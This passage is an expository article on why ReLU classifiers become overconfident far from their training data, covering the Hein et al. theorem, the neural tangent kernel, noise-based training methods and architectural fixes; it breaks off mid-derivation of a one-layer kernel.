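# Why ReLU networks give high-confidence predictions far from their training data, and what the neural tangent kernel says about it

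## What a ReLU classifier computes, and how a very wide one becomes a kernel method

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose hidden units each output max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. The function max(0, t) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is a standard component of image classifiers. ReLU classifiers can be very accurate on inputs that resemble their training data. But as an input moves far from those data in almost any direction, the classifier eventually assigns some class a probability close to 1, even though no training example is nearby. Two kinds of theory each explain part of this behavior. One is geometric and treats the network as a function made of flat pieces. The other covers very wide networks, which under certain conditions train like kernel methods, an older and better understood way of fitting functions.

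Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the effect on ordinary image classifiers. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 0.51% of the test digits. Then they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a factor and searched for the smallest factor at which the network gave some digit a probability of 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5. The same network's average confidence on real test digits was 99.1%, lower than its confidence on the scaled noise. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

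### Logits, softmax and confidence

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a vector of offsets and applies max(0, t) to every entry, except that the last layer omits the max. The network outputs one raw score per class, the logit f_c(x) for class c. Because max(0, t) consists of two linear pieces, the input space divides into finitely many polytopes, called linear regions, and on each region every logit is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). This also holds for networks with convolutions, average or max pooling, and skip connections.

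The softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + …).

Confidence is the largest of the softmax probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the confidence is 0.665. Multiplying the three logits by five keeps their ranking but raises the confidence to 0.993. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits, and the confidence is the larger of that value and one minus it.

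A network small enough to work through by hand already shows the problem. Take one number x as input, two hidden units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and two classes with logits A = 2h₁ − h₂ and B = h₁ + h₂. Between 0 and 1 the logits are 2x and x. Beyond 1 they are x + 1 and 2x − 1, so class B overtakes class A at x = 2. Suppose the training data all lie between 0 and 3. On that stretch the logits never differ by more than 1, and the confidence never exceeds 0.73. At x = 12 the logits are 13 and 23 and the confidence in B is 0.99995. Nothing happened between 3 and 12 except that two straight lines kept diverging. (To the left of 0 both logits are constantly 0 and the confidence stays at one half for ever. The certainty theorem of Hein and colleagues has a mild condition that excludes such regions.)

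### Why confidence ought to fall away from the data

A classifier has no evidence about regions without training examples, so a predicted probability near 1 there is unjustified. Hein and colleagues consider low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier. They are thinking of uses such as driving and medical diagnosis, where a system with low confidence can hand over to a second sensor or a doctor.

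One can dispute the requirement, because confident extrapolation is sometimes correct. If two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance but different means, the true probability of each class is the sigmoid of an affine function, which tends to 0 or 1 along almost every ray. But a ReLU network extrapolates this way whatever the data look like. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that continuing an affine piece beyond the data is correct only when the mechanism that generated the data is also affine, which they think is seldom the case.

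A radial basis function network meets this requirement. Its logits have the form Σᵢ α_cᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), a sum of bumps centred on the training points xᵢ. Far from all of these points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax is nearly uniform. Hein and colleagues calculated the distance needed for this to hold. With ten classes, γ = 1, and coefficients whose absolute differences between any two classes sum to at most 10, every class probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 when x is at least 2.16 units from the nearest training point.

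### Two ways of being far from the data

"Far from the data" can mean two things, and ReLU networks behave differently in each case. An input is far along a ray when it has the form tx, where x is a fixed direction and t grows without limit. An unfamiliar input has ordinary size but is unlike the training data, such as noise at normal brightness or a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no valid image is far along a ray. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem, which concerns unbounded t, therefore does not directly apply to images.

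Confidence usually drops on unfamiliar inputs. The digit network's average confidence was 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothing and 0.463 on noise blurred into image-like blotches. A sensible confidence for a ten-class network shown noise would be 0.1, so 0.463 is too high, though far from certainty. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell less, from 0.949 on its own test images to 0.825 on the same kind of noise. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), the drop may reflect a general pattern in which predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs diverge from the training distribution. This constant is close to the best guess available without looking at the input.

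These are averages, and exceptions are easy to find. When Hein and colleagues scaled noise images until the digit network was 99.9% confident and then projected them back into the valid range, confidence stayed above 95% in 98.7% of cases. When they searched near each noise image for the input that most raised the network's confidence, average confidence was 1.000 on every dataset. A network can therefore give a near-certain prediction for an input of ordinary size. The ray theorem shows that moving far enough in almost any direction also produces near-certain predictions, without a search.

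### Kernels and the functions they fit

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions for any weights, trained or untrained. Rocha and colleagues use these regions, which are polytopes, to describe what the architecture can represent, and the neural tangent kernel to describe what gradient descent converges to.

A kernel method starts with a feature map Φ, a fixed rule that turns an input x into a possibly infinite vector of features. It then fits functions that are linear in those features, f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩. The kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, K(x, x') = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x')⟩, and measures the similarity between inputs. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) defines a kernel without reference to a feature map, as any symmetric function for which Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, for any points xᵢ and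 coefficients cᵢ. Every such function has a feature map, so a user can work with K alone without writing down the features.

Given training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ, kernel regression without noise predicts

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each training input, and y is the column of targets. The matrix K must be invertible. The prediction is a weighted sum of the functions K(·, xᵢ), with weights K⁻¹y.

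If Φ(x) = (1, x), then K(x, x') = 1 + xx' and the available functions are straight lines. With the single training point x = 1, y = 3, the matrix K is the number 2 and the formula gives f(x) = 1.5(1 + x). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, and this one has the smallest value of intercept squared plus slope squared, 4.5. With a second training point, x = 0, y = 1, the formula gives 1 + 2x, the only line through both points.

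The quantity that the formula minimises has a general name. The functions that a kernel can fit are the finite sums Σᵢ cᵢK(·, xᵢ) together with their limits, and they make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of the kernel. Its squared norm ‖f‖² is Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) for a finite sum, and for the straight lines above it equals intercept squared plus slope squared. A small norm means a simple function, in the kernel's own sense of simple. The word "reproducing" refers to the identity f(x) = ⟨f, K(·, x)⟩: one obtains the value of f at x as an inner product. A bound follows at once,

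|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √K(x, x),

so if K(x, x) stays below some constant for all x, no function in the space can grow without limit. For 1 + xx' the quantity K(x, x) is 1 + x², and the functions do grow. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/γ²) it is always 1. Predictions with that kernel fade to zero far from the data, for the same reason that the bumps of a radial basis function network do. How a kernel method extrapolates is thus largely a matter of how K(x, xᵢ) behaves as x moves away.

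The same formula has a probabilistic reading. A Gaussian process is a random function F whose values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, with a kernel as the covariance between F(x) and F(x'). Suppose F has mean zero before any data arrive, and condition it on passing through the training points. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the mean of the conditioned process is exactly k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, the minimum-norm fit. The process also supplies a variance,

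K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x),

which measures how uncertain the value at x remains. In the example with the single point at x = 1, the variance works out as (x − 1)²/2. At x = 101 the mean prediction is 153 and the standard deviation about 71, so the prediction and the doubt about it grow together. A user who looks only at the mean would miss this. The variance does not depend on the targets y at all, only on where the training inputs lie, and it is trustworthy only insofar as the chosen kernel suits the function.

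### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but near its starting point it is approximately so. Write θ for the vector of all weights and θ₀ for their random initial values. To first order,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is a linear model in θ − θ₀, though usually far from linear in x, and its feature map is the gradient. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the kernel that belongs to it:

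Θ(x, x') = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x')⟩.

It measures how much a small training step on x' alters the output at x.

For a network with one hidden layer of m units, f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩), the gradient has two sorts of entries, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write out for a general activation. The derivative with respect to an output weight vⱼ is the unit's activation, max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩)/√m. With respect to the incoming weights wⱼ it is vⱼx/√m if the unit is active at x, and zero if not. The kernel is therefore an average over the m units:

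Θ(x, x') = (1/m) Σⱼ [ max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩) max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x'⟩) + vⱼ² ⟨x, x'⟩ · 1(unit j is active at both x and x') ].

The first term alone is the last-layer kernel, which governs a wide network when only the output weights are trained. The second term contains an on-off switch, which causes the roughness close up.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this object and showed why it matters. Suppose the weights follow the gradient of the squared error ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² downhill in continuous time. By the chain rule, the output at any x, in the training set or not, then changes at the rate

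df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This holds at any width, but Θ depends on the weights, so it is random at initialisation and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, Θ at initialisation converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays at that function throughout training.

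The one-layer formula makes the reason plausible. At the start of training, the kernel is an average of m independent random terms, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as m grows. During training, each unit contributes to the output with a factor 1/√m, so its weights receive gradients of order 1/√m and move a distance of that order. This changes each unit's contribution to the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and the m changes add up to a total that does not shrink as m grows. The kernel, being an average, changes only about as much as a typical term does, and that change goes to zero as m grows.

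The original proof assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which the ReLU lacks because of its kink. Jacot and colleagues remark, however, that the assumption does not seem strictly necessary. In their experiments with ReLU networks, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps when each layer had 500 units, but stayed almost fixed with 10,000.

Once Θ is constant, the equation for df(x)/dt is linear and has an explicit solution. Training to convergence yields

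f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [ f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y₀ ],

where Θ supplies the entries of k(x) and K, f₀ is the network's random initial function, and y₀ lists the values of f₀ at the training inputs. The bracket is zero at every training point and averages to zero over random initialisations. What remains is kernel regression, or equally the mean of a Gaussian process with covariance Θ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the corresponding fact about weights: gradient descent on the linearised model ends at the solution nearest to θ₀, which is where the minimum norm comes from. The Gaussian process reading covers the mean only. Wide networks at initialisation are themselves Gaussian processes, but with a covariance different from Θ, so the scatter among networks trained from different random starts is in general not the conditioned variance that Θ would give.

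An influential version of this result assumed that the test input has length at most 1, which would prevent its use for inputs far from the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, argue that the limit holds without this assumption. The formula also applies to training with squared error, whereas most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class.

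### The lazy regime

In lazy training, the weights move so little that the linear approximation stays accurate to the end. Networks that train this way are said to be in the lazy regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the scale of the output, rather than width itself, causes this behavior. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, f(w) = α(w² − 1), which starts at w = 1, and its output must reach 1. With α = 1, the weight must grow to 1.414, and the derivative of f changes by 41%. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005 and the derivative changes by half a percent, so a straight-line approximation would work just as well.

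Wide networks become lazy because the usual factor of 1/√m, where m is the number of units, is a large output scale in this sense. If the factor is 1/m instead, with a learning rate to match, the individual units keep moving however wide the network is. This second scaling gives the mean-field limit, which no fixed kernel describes. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the lazy regime's fixed kernel cannot capture feature learning, in which a network reorganises its internal representations to suit the data. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition did worse when made lazy. The NTK is thus an exact theory of an idealised network, and experiments are needed to determine how far its predictions apply to working classifiers.

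### Lipschitz and Hölder continuity

How fast a function grows far from the data is a separate question from how sharply it can change between two nearby inputs. A function g is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y, which limits its steepness everywhere. It is Hölder-1/2 if there is a constant C such that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ C√|x − y| for all x and y, which is a weaker condition when x and y are close together. The square root is the standard example of a function that is Hölder-1/2, with C = 1, but not Lipschitz. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the change in its input, and this ratio grows without bound as the interval shrinks towards 0.

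Both notions apply to feature maps, with the length of a vector in place of the absolute value. They matter there because of an inequality that Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, use to pass from the kernel to the functions it fits:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖.

If the feature map is Lipschitz, every function in the RKHS is Lipschitz too, with a constant proportional to its norm.

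Roughness at small distances and growth at large ones are independent, as two kernels on the real line show. The kernel K(x, x') = 1 + xx' has a Lipschitz feature map, because the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(y) is exactly |x − y|, but every non-constant function in its space grows without limit. For the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x'|), every function in the space is bounded, because K(x, x) is always 1. Its feature map is Hölder-1/2 but not Lipschitz, because the squared distance between Φ(x) and Φ(y) is 2 − 2exp(−|x − y|), which is about 2|x − y| for close points. For example, two inputs 0.0001 apart have feature vectors 0.014 apart. The NTK of a ReLU network has both problems. Its values grow in proportion to the size of the input, and Bietti and Mairal proved that its feature map is not Lipschitz for networks with one hidden layer.

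## The proof that confidence tends to certainty along almost every ray

On each linear region, the logits of a ReLU network have the form Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a vector of offsets. Hein and colleagues proved that if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every direction x, the softmax probability of some class at tx tends to 1 as t grows. The result does not depend on the training data and holds for any weights that satisfy this condition, trained or random.

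### The affine pieces

At a given input, each hidden unit is either on, in which case it passes its value through unchanged, or off, in which case it outputs zero. Let Σ₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of the first hidden layer that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and define Σ₂ likewise for the second layer. Multiplying by these matrices has the same effect as applying max(0, t), so a network with two hidden layers computes

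f(x) = W₃Σ₂(W₂Σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Vx + a, with

V = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁ and a = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁b₁ + W₃Σ₂b₂ + b₃.

In a deeper network, V is a product of more factors. V and a stay the same until some unit switches on or off, so a linear region is a set of inputs that share one on-off pattern. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces. Such a set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

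A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to follow the rest of the proof. Let class B have the constant logit 0 and class A the logit

z = max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, x − 1) − 0.5,

which is then also the difference between the two logits. Below 0 both units are off and z = −0.5. Between 0 and 1 only one is on and z = x − 0.5. Above 1 both are on and z = 0.5x. Suppose the training examples of class B lie near 0 and those of class A near 1. The confidence is 62% at both places, a modest figure. At x = 10, where there are no data, z is 5 and the confidence in A is 99.3%. At x = 20 it is 99.995%.

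### Why every ray ends in one region

A ray cannot leave a region and come back to it, because each region is convex and so contains the segment between any two of its points. So the ray crosses each region in at most one unbroken stretch. Since there are finitely many regions and the ray is infinitely long, one of these stretches must be infinitely long. Beyond some scale t₀, all points tx therefore lie in a single region, where one matrix V and one vector a describe the network.

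The proof gives no estimate of t₀. If a unit's input along the ray is b + st, the unit switches at t = −b/s, which can be very large when s is close to zero. In the example, the last switch happens at x = 1, the edge of the data.

### From growing gaps to certainty

Write v_c for the row of V that belongs to class c, and let k be the class for which ⟨v_c, x⟩ is largest. Beyond t₀, class k leads class c by

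f_k(tx) − f_c(tx) = t⟨v_k − v_c, x⟩ + a_k − a_c.

The factor multiplying t is positive for every other class, so every lead grows in proportion to t, apart from a constant that soon ceases to matter. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_k) gives

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{c≠k} exp(−[f_k(tx) − f_c(tx)])).

All the exponentials in the sum shrink to zero, so p_k tends to 1. Although the logits grow linearly, 1 − p_k shrinks exponentially. In the example, it falls by a factor of ten for every further 4.6 units of x. The predicted class is the one whose logit rises fastest in that direction, which need not be the class of the nearest training examples.

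Confidence can tend to 1 along a ray only if one class's lead over every other class grows without limit, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) show in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Any design that keeps the logits bounded, as layer normalisation does, therefore avoids the problem. Batch normalisation does not avoid it, because it rescales activations by statistics gathered during training, which keeps the logits in range for the training set but not for an arbitrary test input.

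### What "almost every" leaves out

The phrase "almost every ray" excludes directions in which two classes tie for first place. Suppose the logits of a two-class network in the positive quadrant are x₁ and x₂. Along the direction (1, 1) they are always equal, so the confidence is one half at every distance. Along (1, 0.99) the first logit exceeds the second by 0.01t, which gives a confidence of about 52% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 1,000. The directions that tie satisfy ⟨v_k − v_c, x⟩ = 0. As long as the rows v_k and v_c differ, these directions lie on a hyperplane, which has zero volume, so a direction drawn from any continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on it.

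If the two rows are identical, the equation holds for every x and the tie fills the whole region. This happens in the one-dimensional example when x is negative. Both hidden units are off, so both rows of V are zero, z stays at −0.5, and the confidence (now in class B) stays at 62% however far x is from zero. For positive x, the confidence still tends to certainty, because identical rows in one region affect only the rays that end there. The condition is stricter than the proof needs, since identical rows among losing classes don't prevent the confidence from tending to certainty.

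The theorem also covers the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. With a multiplier of 0.01, the example has no flat side. Its z at x = −1,000 is about −5.5, which gives 99.6% confidence in class B.

Hein and colleagues call the exceptional case of identical rows "hardly imaginable" in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022) gives a lower bound on how common exceptions are in random networks. If the weights follow a distribution symmetric about zero and the network has a single output, the probability that it is constant on the region around a given point is at least 2^−n, where n is the number of units in the last hidden layer. The bound is a quarter for two units and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. The true probability may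 be higher, and training can change it.

At least one trained image classifier has been found to be flat far from its data, like the left side of the example. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) took several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and started from photographs in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes. They moved away from these photographs in random noise directions and averaged the confidence over 100 such paths. Even networks trained to be less confident on foreign photographs ended at maximal confidence. The only exceptions were their own design and a network trained with GOOD, a method that pushes down a guaranteed upper bound on the confidence around foreign images. In every outer region they examined, all units in the GOOD network's last hidden layer were off, which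 makes its output constant there. This flatness came with a drop in accuracy to about 87%, from 95% for an ordinarily trained network, and nobody has proved that it extends to every direction.

### When only one feature grows

The convexity argument works for any half-line x₀ + tu, whatever the starting point x₀ and direction u, which is why the paths that began at photographs behaved as they did. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) apply the same idea to tables of data such as hospital records, where one measurement may become extreme while the others stay ordinary. The leads then depend on a single column of V. If that column has no duplicate entries (and, in their version, V has no zeros), confidence again tends to 1.

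To see whether a better measure of uncertainty would reveal the problem, they also consider the entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance of the predictions across several networks, and the mutual information between prediction and weights, which is meant to isolate uncertainty about the weights. Under their conditions, these three measures and the largest probability all converge to fixed values as the feature grows. For example, if three networks in an ensemble of five tend to certainty in class A and two in class B, the averaged prediction approaches 60% A and 40% B. The disagreement does indicate some uncertainty, but far out that uncertainty no longer increases with distance, and if all five networks agree there is none.

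Time, unlike a pixel value, has no natural upper limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and the date of the scan. Their training data come from 2005 to 2008 and their later test data from 2016 onwards, so the later test dates lie well outside the training range. They prove that a ReLU classifier with fixed weights becomes overconfident in such long-term predictions, and the result also holds for networks that adapt to each patient's history.

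The proof requires the network to have finitely many linear pieces, so it doesn't cover smooth activations. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to the GELU, a smoothed ReLU that many large models use. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network and found that its output diverged from the target on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows in a straight line on one side and fades to zero on the other.

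### Why temperature scaling and rejection thresholds fail

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T fitted on held-out data. It rarely overfits and never changes a prediction, but it shrinks the gaps between logits by the same factor for every input, as *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) notes. However large T is, confidence still tends to certainty along the same rays, but farther out. In the one-dimensional example, T = 10 moves the point of 99.3% confidence from x = 10 to x = 100. It also lowers the confidence at the training examples near x = 1 from 62% to 51%.

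A rejection threshold does not solve the problem either, because a classifier that declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 90%, or even 99.9%, will still answer for every input far enough along almost any ray. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN, a well-known method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, is especially unsuited to the task because, in addition to temperature scaling, it first shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises confidence.

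They conclude that no method working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because a rule that flagged extremely large logit gaps would catch an input a million units away. But it would miss the many inputs whose gap has grown only to the size usual for genuine examples, and in the digit network of Hein and colleagues, noise reaches that point after very little scaling. Capping the gap has a similar weakness, because the cap must be high enough to allow 99% confidence on real digits, and distant inputs will then reach it. A temperature that depended on the input could stop the growth if it rose at least in proportion to t, but held-out data from the usual range don't show how it should behave far away.

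A classifier trained with cross-entropy uses the softmax to turn logits into estimates of class probabilities, so the softmax can't be replaced without consequence.

### The contrast with radial basis functions

Radial basis function networks, with logits Σᵢ α_cᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), show that certainty far from the data is not an unavoidable property of classifiers. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value of Σᵢ |α_cᵢ − α_dᵢ| over all pairs of classes c and d. Hein and colleagues proved that with K classes, every class probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as

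r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

Every bump has height at most exp(−γr²) at x, so any two logits differ by at most A·exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this at most log(1 + Kε). The ratio of any two class probabilities is then at most 1 + Kε, so every class probability is close to 1/K.

Here the gap between logits shrinks exponentially with distance, whereas in a ReLU network it grows linearly. The theorem also gives a specific distance, which depends only weakly on the size of the coefficients. In the earlier ten-class case, raising A from 10 to 100 increases this distance only from 2.16 to 2.64.

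A comparable example to the earlier one has one training point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 3, with γ = 1 and a logit difference of 5exp(−x²) − 5exp(−(x − 3)²). The confidence is 99.3% at x = 0 but falls to 52.3% at x = −2 and 50.0% at x = −3. Hein and colleagues described finding a neural network with a comparable guarantee as a very important open problem.

### Training for low confidence on noise

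Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), trains on equal numbers of real and noise images. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and half are uniformly random pixels. The method then blurs all the noise images and stretches them back to the full brightness range. For real images, the loss is the usual cross-entropy. For a noise image, it is the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is smallest when all classes are equally probable.

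The drawback of CEDA is that the noise samples are sparse in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and confidence can be high between them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore penalises the worst input in a neighbourhood of each noise image Z:

loss = cross-entropy on real images + λ · average over Z of [ max over u of max_c log p_c(u) ],

where u ranges over images that differ from Z by at most 0.3 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 1. At each training step, a search of 40 gradient steps looks for the worst u. For the final test, a longer search of 200 steps looked for high confidence around fresh noise images. The table gives the results of Hein and colleagues for ordinary training, CEDA and ACET, in that order. The last column gives the median factor from their noise-scaling experiment, for ordinary training and ACET only.

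| Training data | Test error (%) | Confidence on adversarially chosen noise | Median scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 / 0.74 / 0.66 | 1.000 / 0.102 / 0.162 | 1.5 / 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.53 / 3.50 / 3.52 | 1.000 / 0.946 / 0.101 | 28.1 / 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87 / 8.87 / 8.44 | 1.000 / 0.985 / 0.112 | 8.1 / 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97 / 32.74 / 32.24 | 1.000 / 0.985 / 0.013 | 9.9 / 9.9 |

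On CIFAR-10, ACET reduced confidence on adversarially chosen noise from 1.000 to 0.112, close to the ideal of 0.1 for ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. CEDA reduced confidence on plain noise from 0.825 to the ideal 0.100, but gave almost no protection against adversarially chosen noise. It was sufficient only on MNIST. ACET also reduced confidence on deliberately altered test images, from 1.000 to 0.633 on CIFAR-10, although its training included no such images.

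The benefit for real photographs was uneven. With ACET, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.764. Training on noise evidently does little to lower confidence on images from other datasets that share the texture and layout of the training set.

### Why training cannot remove the effect

Valid images occupy a bounded box, and within it a network can learn to give low confidence on noise. It has enough linear regions to keep its logits nearly equal on noise while separating them on real images. But every input that CEDA or ACET penalises lies inside the box or within 0.3 of it, so neither loss constrains the slopes further out. Drawing noise from a larger box would only move the boundary. Since the theorem holds for all weights without identical rows, training can remove the effect only by making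 the outer regions flat, which neither loss requires.

The scaling factors are consistent with this. ACET raised the median from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, so the network's confidence stayed low for longer but still rose to certainty. ACET made no difference on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, the search still found a factor, but it was so large that the leading class must have gained, on average, only a few quadrillionths of a logit per unit of scaling, which is very nearly the flat exception.

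Hein and colleagues also clipped the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range and counted how often networks stayed above 95% confidence. Ordinary networks almost always did. For ACET networks the rate was zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but 50.2% on SVHN, so ACET can fail inside the image range as well. Multiplying uniform noise by about 50 and clipping it leaves about 98% of the pixel values at full brightness. The SVHN network had evidently not learned to give low confidence on nearly blank white images, which look nothing like the blurred noise in its training.

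Outlier exposure replaces the noise in CEDA with real photographs of other things. Rashid and colleagues plotted the confidence of a network trained this way on a two-class toy problem. The confidence fell at first as inputs moved away from the data, then rose again further out.

Later tests of ACET gave mixed results. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) applied ACET to neighbourhoods of small web photographs instead of noise. They then ran a stronger search, with 500 steps and 50 random restarts, around each of 200 uniform noise images. The search succeeded if it found an input on which the network's confidence exceeded its median confidence on genuine test images. Against ACET, it succeeded for none of the noise images on MNIST or CIFAR-10, 3.0% on SVHN and 3.5% on CIFAR-100. Against outlier exposure, it succeeded for 100% on all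 four datasets.

ACET did much worse around real photographs. Meinke and colleagues retrained it on CIFAR-10 and measured how often a genuine test image received more confidence than a foreign one. The figure was 89.2% for photographs of classrooms, but fell to 3.7% after a search that could change each pixel by at most 0.01. One reason to distrust earlier, better figures is that ACET makes the network flat around foreign images. A gradient search stops where the gradient is exactly zero, even if a high-confidence input lies nearby. The value of 0.112 on CIFAR-10 is therefore the worst that one search found, and the true worst case may be higher.

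### Changing the architecture instead

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the effect. Meinke and Hein supplied one within a year, using the idea behind radial basis functions. They keep the ReLU classifier and blend its probabilities p_c(x) with the uniform distribution:

q_c(x) = w(x)·p_c(x) + (1 − w(x))/K.

The weight w(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from the same source as the training data. It is computed from two mixtures of Gaussians, one fitted to the training images and the other to a large collection of unrelated images, with the Gaussians in the second mixture forced to be wider. Far from all data the wider Gaussians dominate, so w(x) tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K, no matter how certain the ReLU network is.

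In a one-dimensional example with two classes and one Gaussian bump of each kind, both centred at 0 with standard deviations 1 and 2, w is already about 0.005 at x = 4, so the confidence there cannot exceed 50.25%. Blending never changes which class ranks first, but joint training also changes the classifier, and test error on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.3% to 25.9% as a result. Test error hardly changed on the other datasets. Gaussian bumps also model images too crudely to give guarantees for out-of-distribution images close to in-distribution ones.

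Meinke and colleagues later replaced the mixtures with a second ReLU network. They set w(x) to the sigmoid of this network's output and forced all weights of its last layer to be negative. By the convexity argument, the activations of its last hidden layer along a ray eventually take the form tUx + d for some fixed matrix U and vector d. ReLU activations are never negative, so no entry of Ux can be negative. If at least one entry is positive, the linear growth that makes an ordinary network overconfident instead drives this network's output to minus infinity, because the last layer's weights are negative. Then w tends to 0 and confidence tends to 1/K. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

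The guarantee does not hold in directions where Ux = 0, because the second network's output is then constant and w may stay high. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by maximising the network's output far from the origin. In all 100 directions the search produced, w fell to zero.

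## Why a wide ReLU network's predictions grow in a straight line

The convexity argument proves that the logits of a ReLU network eventually follow straight lines along every ray, but it does not give the slopes of those lines. It also relies on a finite number of linear regions, and an infinitely wide network has infinitely many. For networks in the lazy regime, the neural tangent kernel gives the slopes and also applies at infinite width. With a single hidden layer, the kernel's formula is short enough that one can work out the prediction of an infinitely wide trained network on a pocket calculator.

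### The kernel for one hidden layer

Take a network with m hidden units and no offsets (usually called biases),

f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

whose weights all start as independent standard normal numbers. The 2 under the root is a convention that keeps signals from shrinking in deep ReLU networks. As m grows, the average over units in the tangent kernel becomes an expectation over a single random weight vector w:

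K(x, x') = 2⟨x, x'⟩ · P(w is active at both x and x') + 2E[max(0, ⟨w, x⟩) max(0, ⟨w, x'⟩)].

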